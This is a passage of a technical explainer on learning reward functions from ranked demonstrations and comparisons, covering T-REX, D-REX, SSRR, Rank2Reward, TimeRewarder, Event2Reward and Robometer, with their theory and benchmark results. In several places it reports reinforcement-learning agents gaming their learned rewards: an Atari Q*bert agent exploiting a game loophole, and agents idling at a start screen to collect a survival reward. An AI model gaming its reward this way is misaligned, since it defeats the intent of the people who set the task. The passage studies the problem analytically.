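On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by this amount wherever the best policy goes and too high by the same amount wherever the agent goes, which explains the factor of 2. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the discounted errors over an endless trajectory. The term ε_F is the largest difference between the trained agent and the best policy in the expected discounted total of any one feature. The theorem assumes that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

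Suppose the best policy has a return of 9, the demonstrations average 6 and γ is 0.9. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.1, the last term is 2, and the agent is sure to beat the average demonstration as long as ε_F is below 1. If the largest error is 0.15, the last term is 3, which is the entire gap between the best policy and the average demonstration, so the guarantee no longer holds however well the training goes.

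The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the largest error at every step, and a reward may be badly wrong only in states that neither policy visits. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to satisfy because the left side grows, but worse demonstrations probably make the reward harder to learn. The theorem guarantees an improvement only on the average demonstration, and the best demonstration may be much better than the average.

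In practice, nobody can check this condition, because the return of the best policy, the return of the demonstrations and the error of the learned reward all depend on the true reward, which is unknown. ε_F also depends on the policy that is optimal for the true reward. The theorem helps explain why extrapolation is possible, but we can't use it to certify a particular learned reward.

### How many comparisons are enough

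According to a corollary in the same paper, it takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random half-space constraints to remove x% of the ambiguity. That is 3.3 constraints for 90% and 6.6 for 99%, or four and seven in whole numbers. The formula comes from assuming that each comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that are left.

The corollary is optimistic even for random constraints. Its proof assumes that every wrong set of weights is equally likely to be ruled out, but weights pointing close to the true direction usually survive, because a constraint rules them out only if its boundary falls in the narrow gap between the two directions. With two features and evenly distributed random cuts, k comparisons leave an average of 1/(k + 1) of the circle of possible directions, so removing 90% on average takes nine comparisons and removing 99% takes 99. The corollary is more accurate when there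 are many features, because most wrong directions are then almost at right angles to the true one, and each of the first few cuts removes about half of those left.

Real comparisons aren't random. For each Atari game in the T-REX experiments, the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. Demonstrations from one learner also tend to improve in several ways at once, so even a thousand comparisons may not show which improvement the judge cares about. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining random constraints on the true reward is infeasible. Their method, D-REX, instead adds noise to a cloned policy to produce varied trajectories it can rank automatically.

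The features may also be inadequate. If the judge dislikes a noisy motor and no feature measures noise, no choice of weights is right, and more comparisons only narrow the search to a wrong answer. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a relatively small number of comparisons can in principle guarantee generalisation to all trajectories if the true reward is linear in known features. Without that assumption, the paper's guarantee covers only the demonstrations. T-REX learns its features from images, so its users can't tell in advance whether the features are good enough.

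### What unlimited data would leave open

Some of the ambiguity would remain even if the judge compared every possible pair of trajectories infinitely often. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward *partially identifiable* if even infinite data cannot single it out, and describes the remaining ambiguity by the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same.

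The best-known of these changes is *potential shaping*. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds its change to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ rises as the gripper gets closer to the target, the arm earns a bonus for approaching and loses it for retreating. Along a trajectory of n steps, almost all of these terms cancel, so the return changes by only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over an infinite trajectory, the first term goes to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999.

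How much the data determine about the reward depends on whether the judge compares whole trajectories or fragments, and whether the judge makes mistakes. The table summarises the results of Skalse and colleagues.

| Unlimited comparisons of | Left open by Bradley-Terry probabilities | Left open by a noiseless order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach | The same, plus the scale of the reward and possibly more |
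| Fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions | The same, plus the scale and, in some environments, other changes that keep individual rewards in order |

A judge who makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes reveals how much better one trajectory is than another, while a perfect judge reveals only which is better. If the judge picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, the two returns differ by about 1, and if 95% of the time, by about 3.

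The size of the difference in reward matters when an action's results are uncertain. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so it is worth taking. If the prize is 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, noiseless comparisons rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so no number of them would show whether the agent should gamble.

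Bradley-Terry probabilities distinguish the two cases in theory, but telling them apart in practice would take an enormous amount of data. The judge would prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons with a prize of 11, and about once in 8,100 with a prize of 9. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on infinite data and on the exact form of the judge's mistakes.

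A ranking computed from the game score doesn't contain these probabilities, so the sizes of the gaps between T-REX's predicted returns come from the network and its training. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, cites a classical result that the model's best-fitting scores are determined, up to a constant, if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A perfectly consistent ranking doesn't meet this condition, because the worst trajectory never wins.

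Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it changes both returns by the same amount. The constant is harmless if all attempts last equally long, but if an attempt can end early, the constant can reverse the task, as Knox and colleagues point out. An arm that gets −1 per step until it touches the target should hurry, but if 2 is added to every reward, it gets +1 per step and should never touch the target. The fragments in the table avoid the problem because their lengths vary. In the Atari experiments with T-REX, a sigmoid kept every reward above zero, so prolonging the game always earned more. That may suit many games, but it came from the designers' choice of a sigmoid, not from the ranking.

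Potential shaping and scale don't affect which policies are optimal, so EPIC and STARC, two measures of the distance between rewards, are designed to ignore them. All these results assume that the environment stays the same. When it changes, for example from a simulator to a real robot, the agent may encounter transitions that were impossible during reward learning, and the comparisons don't constrain the rewards for those transitions. Demonstrations constrain the reward even less. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the reward can depend on the next state, a reward inferred from a policy may take arbitrary expected values wherever the environment's response to an action has changed.

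### Whether people compare summed rewards

So far we have assumed that the judge adds up the rewards in each trajectory and usually prefers the higher sum. Knox and colleagues call this the *partial-return* model and argue that it describes people badly. Suppose the arm gets −1 for every step until it touches the target, and a person compares two clips of two steps each. In one clip the gripper moves straight towards the target, and in the other it moves straight away. Both clips sum to −2, so the model predicts that the person will be indifferent, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

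An alternative model assumes that people compare *regret*, the return that a clip's actions lose compared with the best possible actions. The regret of each step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a and then acting optimally. The clip that moves towards the target has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4 because it wastes two steps and the arm needs two more to get back. The probability of preferring a clip is a logistic function of the difference in regret. Regret also separates the quality of a decision from luck, so buying a lottery ticket is still a poor choice even when the ticket wins.

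If people did judge clips by regret, their answers would be more informative. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies, even if people make no mistakes. Optimal clips have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal.

To test the model on people, the researchers built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move subtracts a small amount that depends on the road. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, played some rounds and then compared pairs of short clips. Removing workers who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out answers with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

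Those losses mean that the regret model gave the typical answer a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return model. The improvement is real but small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. A more specific and convincing test compared pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start, so they evidently considered what would happen next.

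The learned rewards differed mainly when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model did. With 180 or more, both always led to one, although the regret model's policy usually had a slightly higher return. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the partial return model's results.

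### What the standard loss learns from regret

If people compare regret but the algorithm assumes they compare summed rewards, the usual loss fits the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the negative of a single action's regret, so it is 0 for optimal actions and negative for all others.

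The mistake is less serious than it sounds, because an agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward has the same optimal policies as one that uses the true reward. The advantage equals the true reward after potential shaping with V\* as the potential, averaged over the possible next states. Using it also makes training easier, because the action with the highest immediate reward is already the best one, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial-return assumption works so well even though it describes people badly.

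The learned function is an approximation, though, and its highest value in a state may not be 0. This matters in a task that can end early. If the agent can return to the same state along a path with a positive total reward, it gets the most learned reward by repeating that loop forever. If every such loop has a negative total, it does best by ending the attempt, even when the true task is to keep going.

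A test of this used 90 small grid worlds and simulated judges who compared regret. One agent was trained on the learned function as a reward, and the other took the action with the highest value. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of an attempt moved the highest values closer to 0, but didn't remove the bias completely.

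These results don't apply exactly to T-REX, whose network scores states and doesn't receive the actions as input, although a stack of four Atari frames shows some of the actions' effects. The advantage also depends on how the environment responds to actions. If the arm were heavier, a reward for closeness to the target would still make sense, but the advantages from the original arm might no longer show which movements are best.

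### Other models of the judge

Regret assumes that a judge knows what optimal behaviour looks like. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that the judge may not know this. In their model, the judge adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how well the policy it shows would do afterwards. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) had already proposed a similar model, in which the estimate of the future reflects the judge's own beliefs. They showed that an algorithm can still infer the judge's goals from such choices, whatever those beliefs are.

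In a human study, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Their paper, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a judge who prefers it may teach an imperfect one to drive off the edge. In simulations, it was often worse for judges to assume optimal behaviour than to have a realistic idea of what the agent would be able to do.

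The evidence for regret is also limited. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) notes that the earlier human data came from a task without chance. In such a task, regret is equivalent to the change in expected return, a measure that, unlike regret, increases with good luck when chance is involved. The delivery game therefore shows that people care about where a clip leads, but not that they ignore luck.

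Their own solution is to change how people judge. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward brought their answers close to the chosen model, and so did training them to follow it. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. Training worked less well on a new task, where people no longer followed one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Showing the exact values requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't an option in practice.

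*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes both models as mainstream, while *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using regret when people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning.

More comparisons alone may not identify the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who pay more attention to some pairs than to others and lean towards one answer by default. Suppose people choose the left-hand clip 73% of the time. Its return may be higher by 1, or it may be lower by 1 and the judges may have a strong habit of choosing the left. Unless something limits these habits, any reward can explain the data perfectly, and neither a larger network nor more answers of the same kind will help. Swapping the clips' positions would expose a habit of choosing the left, but a preference for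 smooth-looking movement, for example, would be harder to separate from the reward.

Ranking whole attempts avoids part of the dispute. If two attempts start in the same state, run to their natural end and involve no chance, the regret model and the partial-return model make identical predictions, because no later steps remain to be judged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories for this reason, although this makes it harder to tell which moments made one better. Something similar applies to T-REX when people rank complete demonstrations, since its clips get their labels from the full attempts. The two models can still disagree if the attempts start in different states, end early or involve chance.

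## Producing rankings without a human judge

People need time to rank demonstrations, and they make mistakes. A program can produce a ranking by itself if it has another clue to quality, such as how much random noise it added to an attempt, how long the learner had practised, or how late in a successful attempt a video frame appears. The ranking is accurate only to the extent that the clue matches the quality of the behaviour.

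### Adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published in the same year as T-REX, starts from unranked demonstrations. It first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone at different noise levels. At noise level ε, the agent takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise follows the clone. D-REX records several attempts at each level and ranks those with less noise above those with more. It then fits a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss and trains a policy on that reward with PPO.

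Suppose a clone of the robot arm's demonstrator stops four centimetres from the target. With a little noise it might stop ten centimetres away, and with a lot, thirty. Ranking these attempts by noise level gives the same order that a person gave earlier, without anyone having to look at them.

The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a calculation. If the clone takes the best action in a share β of states, and there are many actions to choose from, an attempt of T steps contains on average

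T(1 − β(1 − ε))

suboptimal actions. With β = 0.8 and 100 steps, that is 20 mistakes without noise, 60 at ε = 0.5 and 100 when every action is random. The formula counts mistakes but ignores what each one costs, so it doesn't guarantee that the return falls. The measurements are more convincing. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, the clone's average return fell almost steadily as the noise increased, until it reached the level of random play.

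For each MuJoCo robot, Brown and colleagues used one demonstration of 1,000 steps and ran the clone five times at each of 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1. For each Atari game, they used ten demonstrations and ran the clone 20 times at each of five noise levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Both setups gave 100 ranked attempts. Two attempts with similar noise can easily be ranked in the wrong order, so for the robots they left out pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. This leaves some comparisons missing, and Kim and colleagues note that their counterexample to the T-REX loss, which relied on missing comparisons, also applies to D-REX.

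The method needed two adjustments for Atari. Brown and colleagues set the lowest noise level above zero because a noiseless clone often got stuck, for instance by never launching a new ball in Breakout. They also added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for just staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. Ranking the recordings last is a human judgement, although it takes very little effort.

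The table gives average true returns. Its last column comes from a control experiment in which the agent earned +1 for every time step.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
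| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, the reward led to a far better policy even though the clone was much worse than the demonstration it copied. On Hopper, however, GAIL reached 2,700 with the same demonstrations. The scores are again the best of three training runs. The Q\*bert agent again exploited a loophole in the game.

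As in T-REX, the sigmoid rewards an agent for surviving longer. The control experiment used a constant reward to test whether this incentive alone could explain the Atari results. D-REX did better than the constant reward in every game except Pong, so the incentive to survive doesn't fully explain them. The constant reward was useless in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing.

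Rewarding survival may still explain much of D-REX's success. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the constant reward was enough to beat the best demonstration. Some of D-REX's advantage in Enduro and Seaquest may also come from the recordings of doing nothing, which lead the learned reward to penalise inactivity, while the constant reward allows it. In Pong, the demonstrator and the clone both won on average, but the D-REX agent lost. Brown and colleagues don't explain why. D-REX may have learned to favour long games, as T-REX did in Pong, but agents rewarded only for long games lost by less.

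### Fitting the noise-performance curve

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this discards useful information. If three attempts, ordered from least to most noise, have predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the loss is lowest when r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. At that point, the comparison with the better attempt pushes r₂ down exactly as hard as the comparison with the worse one pushes it up. The middle attempt's predicted return therefore ends up halfway between the others whether its noise level is 50% or 1%, although 1% noise should hardly affect the return.

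The theorem assumes the three returns can be set independently, which probably exaggerates the problem. A reward network calculates returns from the states visited, and an attempt with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as one with none.

To find out how performance really depends on noise, Chen and colleagues trained good policies for five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks and added noise to them. The returns followed an S-shaped curve,

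σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four letters set the curve's height, steepness and position. This curve explained 99.6% of the variation in return on average, against 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX implies.

Their method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), uses the curve to correct a rough reward:

1. An adversarial IRL method related to GAIL learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations, and the program runs this policy at many noise levels.
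2. The rough reward scores these attempts, and the program fits the S-shaped curve to the scores.
3. A new reward network learns to give each attempt a return equal to the curve's value at its noise level.

The curve smooths out errors in the scores of individual attempts. Chen and colleagues also added noise while learning the rough reward, so that it would be more reliable in the states that noisy attempts reach.

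The middle column of correlations in the table is for D-REX when given the same noisy attempts as SSRR. This separates the effect of better data from the effect of the curve.

| Task | Correlation with true reward: D-REX | D-REX with SSRR's data | SSRR | Best demonstration | D-REX agent | SSRR agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
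| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Nearly all of the improvement in correlation on Hopper came from the better data, while the curve made a very large difference on Ant. The agents' returns somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because Chen and colleagues learned five rewards per method and trained agents on the one that correlated best with the true reward.

They also taught a Sawyer robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis. A person guided the arm through five slow strokes that barely cleared the net. Random joint speeds couldn't be used on this robot, so they added smooth disturbances to its speed commands at nine levels, from zero to eight per stroke. The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, and the ball dropped more sharply, which indicates more spin. These results cover only successful strokes, and one stroke in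 four failed. Without SSRR, the policy from adversarial IRL succeeded 20% of the time.

SSRR depends on a rough initial reward from a method that treats the demonstrator as nearly optimal. If that reward gives a poor estimate of how much noise harms performance, the curve will be wrong too. SSRR also assumes that the curve is S-shaped. Chen and colleagues established this shape with well-trained policies, but SSRR applies it to policies learned from poor demonstrations. *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for long adversarial tasks, builds on D-REX instead because a prescribed curve may bias the estimated returns.

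Both methods depend on noise degrading behaviour in the right way. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) pointed out that the effect of noise depends on when it occurs. A random movement does little while a robot arm is crossing empty space, but it can ruin the attempt when the gripper is closing on an object. They also warned that noise produces only a limited range of bad behaviour. When they instead degraded the policy systematically, the learned rewards correlated with the true reward at least as well as SSRR's.

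*PROF* (2025) uses noisy copies of expert trajectories to choose between reward functions written by a language model, preferring those that score the expert above the copies. It adds no noise to the last step of each copy, because noise there could change whether the trajectory succeeds. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) avoids ranking by noise, on the grounds that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. It also handles demonstrators of different skill, whereas D-REX clones all the demonstrations as if they came from one person.

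### Ranking attempts by practice time

A learner usually gets better with practice, so its later attempts can rank above its earlier ones. Brown and colleagues tested this on the demonstrations from their T-REX robot experiments, ranking them by the order in which the PPO agent produced them instead of by true return. The table shows the distance travelled.

| Task | Demonstrations used | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by training time |
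|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The time-based ranking was about as good as the true one on HalfCheetah and somewhat worse on Hopper. It still beat the best demonstration everywhere except on Ant with 40 attempts, where the true ranking also failed. These are averages over five training runs, so they are more representative than the best-of-three Atari scores. However, the HalfCheetah result with 24 attempts was unstable, with a standard deviation of 57, compared with 4 for the true ranking.

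The experiment still needed a true reward. The PPO agent improved because it was training on one, and the researchers used the true return to pick out the worst attempts. The experiment shows only that attempts can be ranked by how much practice came before them. This would be most useful when the demonstrator is a person learning a task, since people can improve without anyone writing a reward.

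People don't improve steadily, however. A novice who gets tired or tries a new technique may produce a few bad attempts late on, which T-REX can probably tolerate if they are rare. A long plateau could do more harm, because the ranking still puts later attempts above earlier ones when they are no better. The reward network may then learn to favour whatever else changed, such as a new habit that doesn't affect the result.

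### Ranking the frames of a successful attempt

The order of frames in a video of a successful attempt can serve as a ranking, because the task is usually closer to completion at the end than at the start. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) turns that order into a reward. The method needs videos of competent demonstrations, but not recorded actions or failed attempts.

A network gives each frame a score u(s). During training, the program picks two frames from the same video and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to their scores, with the later frame as the winner. Because the formula compares single frames here instead of whole clips, the score measures how far the task has progressed. Yang and colleagues set the score of the first frame to 0, which makes the probability that a frame comes after it

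p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s))).

The reward is log p(s). A frame that looks like the start has p = 0.5 and gives a reward of −0.69, while a frame with a score of 3 has p = 0.95 and gives −0.05. The reward is always negative but gets closer to zero as the task progresses, so the agent does best by getting close to the end quickly.

The method assumes that an optimal demonstration makes progress at every step. Yang and colleagues derive this from a true reward that is always positive, but that condition isn't quite sufficient. If every step gives a reward of 1 forever, the expected future return stays the same. The assumption does hold if every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) use this reward to justify a similar method in *TimeRewarder*.

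The ranking network is unreliable away from the demonstrations. When Yang and colleagues fitted one to 20 demonstrations in a simple maze, it gave high scores to places that no demonstration had visited, and moving towards higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal. They therefore added a discriminator similar to GAIL's. With D(s) as its estimate of the probability that a frame comes from a demonstration, the full reward is

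r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))].

The second term is zero when D(s) is 0.5. When D(s) is 0.1, it subtracts 2.2α, and this penalizes the agent for straying from the demonstrated states. The ranking network stays fixed while the agent trains, but the discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest attempts.

An agent that finds a better way to do the task also leaves the demonstrated states, so it receives the penalty too. Rank2Reward is therefore mainly a way to match good demonstrations from video, with much less room to surpass them than T-REX allows.

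Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tabletop tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. It clearly outperformed the other methods at hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembly. ROT, which compares whole trajectories, was better at pushing an object and opening a door.

Rank2Reward was compared on a physical arm with GAIL, a similar method without the ranking. Both learned to reach a target to within half a centimetre. When pushing an object, GAIL left it 1.26 cm from the goal, while Rank2Reward moved it exactly to the goal. GAIL never learned to push around an obstacle, open a drawer or draw, and it left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. Rank2Reward learned all four tasks in under two hours each and cleared the table. The ranking evidently helps guide the robot when it can't yet imitate the demonstrations.

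### When progress stalls or reverses

Liu and colleagues describe a simple case in which single frames cannot be ranked consistently by their order. A hand reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and withdraws. The hand looks the same while reaching in, four steps from the end, as it does while withdrawing, one step from the end. A network that predicts the remaining time from a single image can only learn the average, 2.5 steps. A ranking network also fails, because the same image comes both before and after the drawer opens, and no score can satisfy both comparisons. They suggest giving the network several recent frames so that it can tell the two movements apart.

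TimeRewarder predicts how much of a video lies between two frames, as a number from −1 to 1, and gives the agent the predicted distance between successive observations as a reward. It trains on frame pairs in both directions, so movements that look like a demonstration played backwards get a negative reward. With 100 videos per task and a success signal, agents succeeded almost every time on nine of ten Meta-World tasks.

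Real failures often look different from a success in reverse. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops a cup while lifting it onto a shelf. Repeating or reversing the frames of successful demonstrations can't show the network a dropped cup if no frame contains one. Adding recordings of drops with time labels makes the problem worse, because the labels keep rising as the cup falls and the model then rewards the action that caused the drop.

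Event2Reward keeps the time labels for smooth successes and adds comparisons around events in other attempts. If the robot drops the cup and picks it up again, frames showing the dropped cup must score lower, by a set margin, than frames from before the drop and after the recovery. Suppose the earlier frame scores 0.6, the recovered one 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. The loss then penalises any score above 0.4 for the dropped cup, and nobody has to decide what percentage of the task the drop undid. During a stall, the score is allowed to change only slightly.

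On four simulated tasks, average success over the course of training was 36.7% with both kinds of label and 19.6% with time labels alone. Time labels plus preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4%, so the benefit came from locating setbacks within an attempt. Comparisons alone didn't work well because all the scores ended up within 0.002 of each other, which gave the agent almost no guidance.

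The combined labels don't fully solve the problem. On held-out attempts with a setback that the robot never recovered from, they satisfied only 54% of the comparisons, compared with 42% for time labels alone. Still, after 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, physical robots succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 38% for the best rival learned reward. But the method reintroduces a judge, since a language model and people both labelled the events. Labelling the five imperfect attempts for a new task took a person about a minute.

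Other recent work also adds information about mistakes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) trains on labels for task stages and errors, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists further repairs based on labelled retries and simulated failures. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) instead checks the frame order within limited windows, so it doesn't require steady progress over the whole attempt. Small windows can reward local consistency too much, and large ones can blur meaningful structure. The scorer also sometimes gives high rewards to attempts that make no progress.

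### Which mistakes the reward network can learn from

The source of a ranking determines which bad behaviour appears in the training data.

| Source of the ranking | Bad behaviour in the data | Bad behaviour usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise (D-REX, SSRR) | Erratic versions of what the demonstrator does | Smooth, purposeful behaviour with the wrong aim |
| Practice time | The learner's earlier and clumsier strategies | Strategies that the learner never tried |
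| Frame order in successes | Unfinished stages of the task | Drops, collisions and other failures |
| Frame order with labelled events | Real stalls, setbacks and recoveries | Failures that nobody recorded or labelled |

Ranking by noise is especially bad at exposing the demonstrator's own habits. If the demonstrator takes a needless detour, the clone copies it, and noise disrupts the detour along with everything else. The highest-ranked attempts then contain the cleanest detours, so the learned reward may favour them. The reward may also mistakenly favour smoothness, because the least noisy attempts are also the least jerky. Ranking by practice time can reveal a bad habit, but only if the learner drops it during practice.

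None of these rankings is likely to include behaviour that exploits a flaw in the learned reward, since such behaviour appears only once an agent trains on that reward. Of the methods here, only Rank2Reward keeps updating part of its reward on the agent's own attempts, and its discriminator lowers the reward for unfamiliar behaviour whether it exploits a flaw or is an improvement.

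## Reward models for physical robots trained on comparisons

T-REX fits a new reward network for every task, so a household robot would need separate rankings for opening drawers, folding towels and stirring pots. Robotics researchers now train one network to score many tasks. It takes a video of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and outputs a reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* describes 114 methods that replace task-by-task reward design in roughly this way.

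When a reward model is also given an instruction, which of two videos is better depends on that instruction. A video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf is a success if the instruction was to put the cup away and a failure if it was to wash the cup. The network has to learn which behaviour satisfies which words, so researchers usually start from a vision-language model already trained on a vast number of images and texts.

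### How Robometer gets its comparisons

These models are usually trained to predict progress, with elapsed time as the label. In a successful recording, the frame halfway through is labeled 0.5 and the last frame 1. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way because elapsed time doesn't measure their progress. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) keeps the time labels for successes and adds comparisons, which only require knowing which of two attempts is better.

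The training set has just over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people working in kitchens. Most show successful demonstrations. About 140,000 come from collections that mix successes with failures. Of those, only about 38,000 show physical robots, and the rest come from simulators.

Nobody had to rank the recordings for this purpose. A program forms pairs in three ways:

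- It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts to which people gave different progress scores.
- It pairs recordings of two different tasks and gives the model the instruction for one of them. The other video counts as worse and gets a progress label of 0 throughout, however skilfully the robot moves.
- It takes part of a successful recording and makes a worse version by playing some of it backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The progress labels fall during the reversed part.

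The program reduces each video to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

Comparisons also make irregular recordings usable. Operators often leave the camera running after the robot has finished, which makes the time labels wrong. Liang and colleagues corrected the end point for each collection after checking ten recordings, and used the most irregular collections only for comparisons.

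### Three outputs and three losses

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, in a version with four billion parameters. It processes the instruction and then the two videos, one after the other. After each frame of the first video, it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the robot has finished. After both videos, it gives the probability that the first is better. The total loss has one term for each output:

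L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success.

The preference term is a cross-entropy, as in T-REX. For progress, the target at frame t of a successful recording with T frames is t/T. The model assigns probabilities to ten values between 0 and 1, and another cross-entropy trains these probabilities to match the target. The average of the ten values, weighted by their probabilities, is later used as the reward. The success term trains the remaining output to be 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards.

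In Robometer, a failed recording without a progress score affects only the preference term of the loss. Robometer has a separate output for preferences, so comparisons change its progress scores only through the layers that all the outputs share, and nothing in the loss forces the better video to get the higher progress score. T-REX instead calculates the preference from the two returns, so each comparison directly raises or lowers the rewards.

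### What the comparisons add

To measure the effect of the comparisons, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of the model and tested them on attempts filmed in new scenes at three universities.

| Training signal | Agreement with time order in successes | Agreement with quality ranking | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
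| Time labels and comparisons, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The quality ranking orders failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ measures agreement with this ranking as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The last column gives the average difference in the final progress score.

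With time labels alone, the score rose during a success but barely separated successes from failures. Comparisons helped a lot, even when the worse video in each pair was artificial or showed another task. How the model compares videos also matters. With a Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately, agreement with the quality ranking was only 0.33. Liang and colleagues think their version works better because the model can process both videos together.

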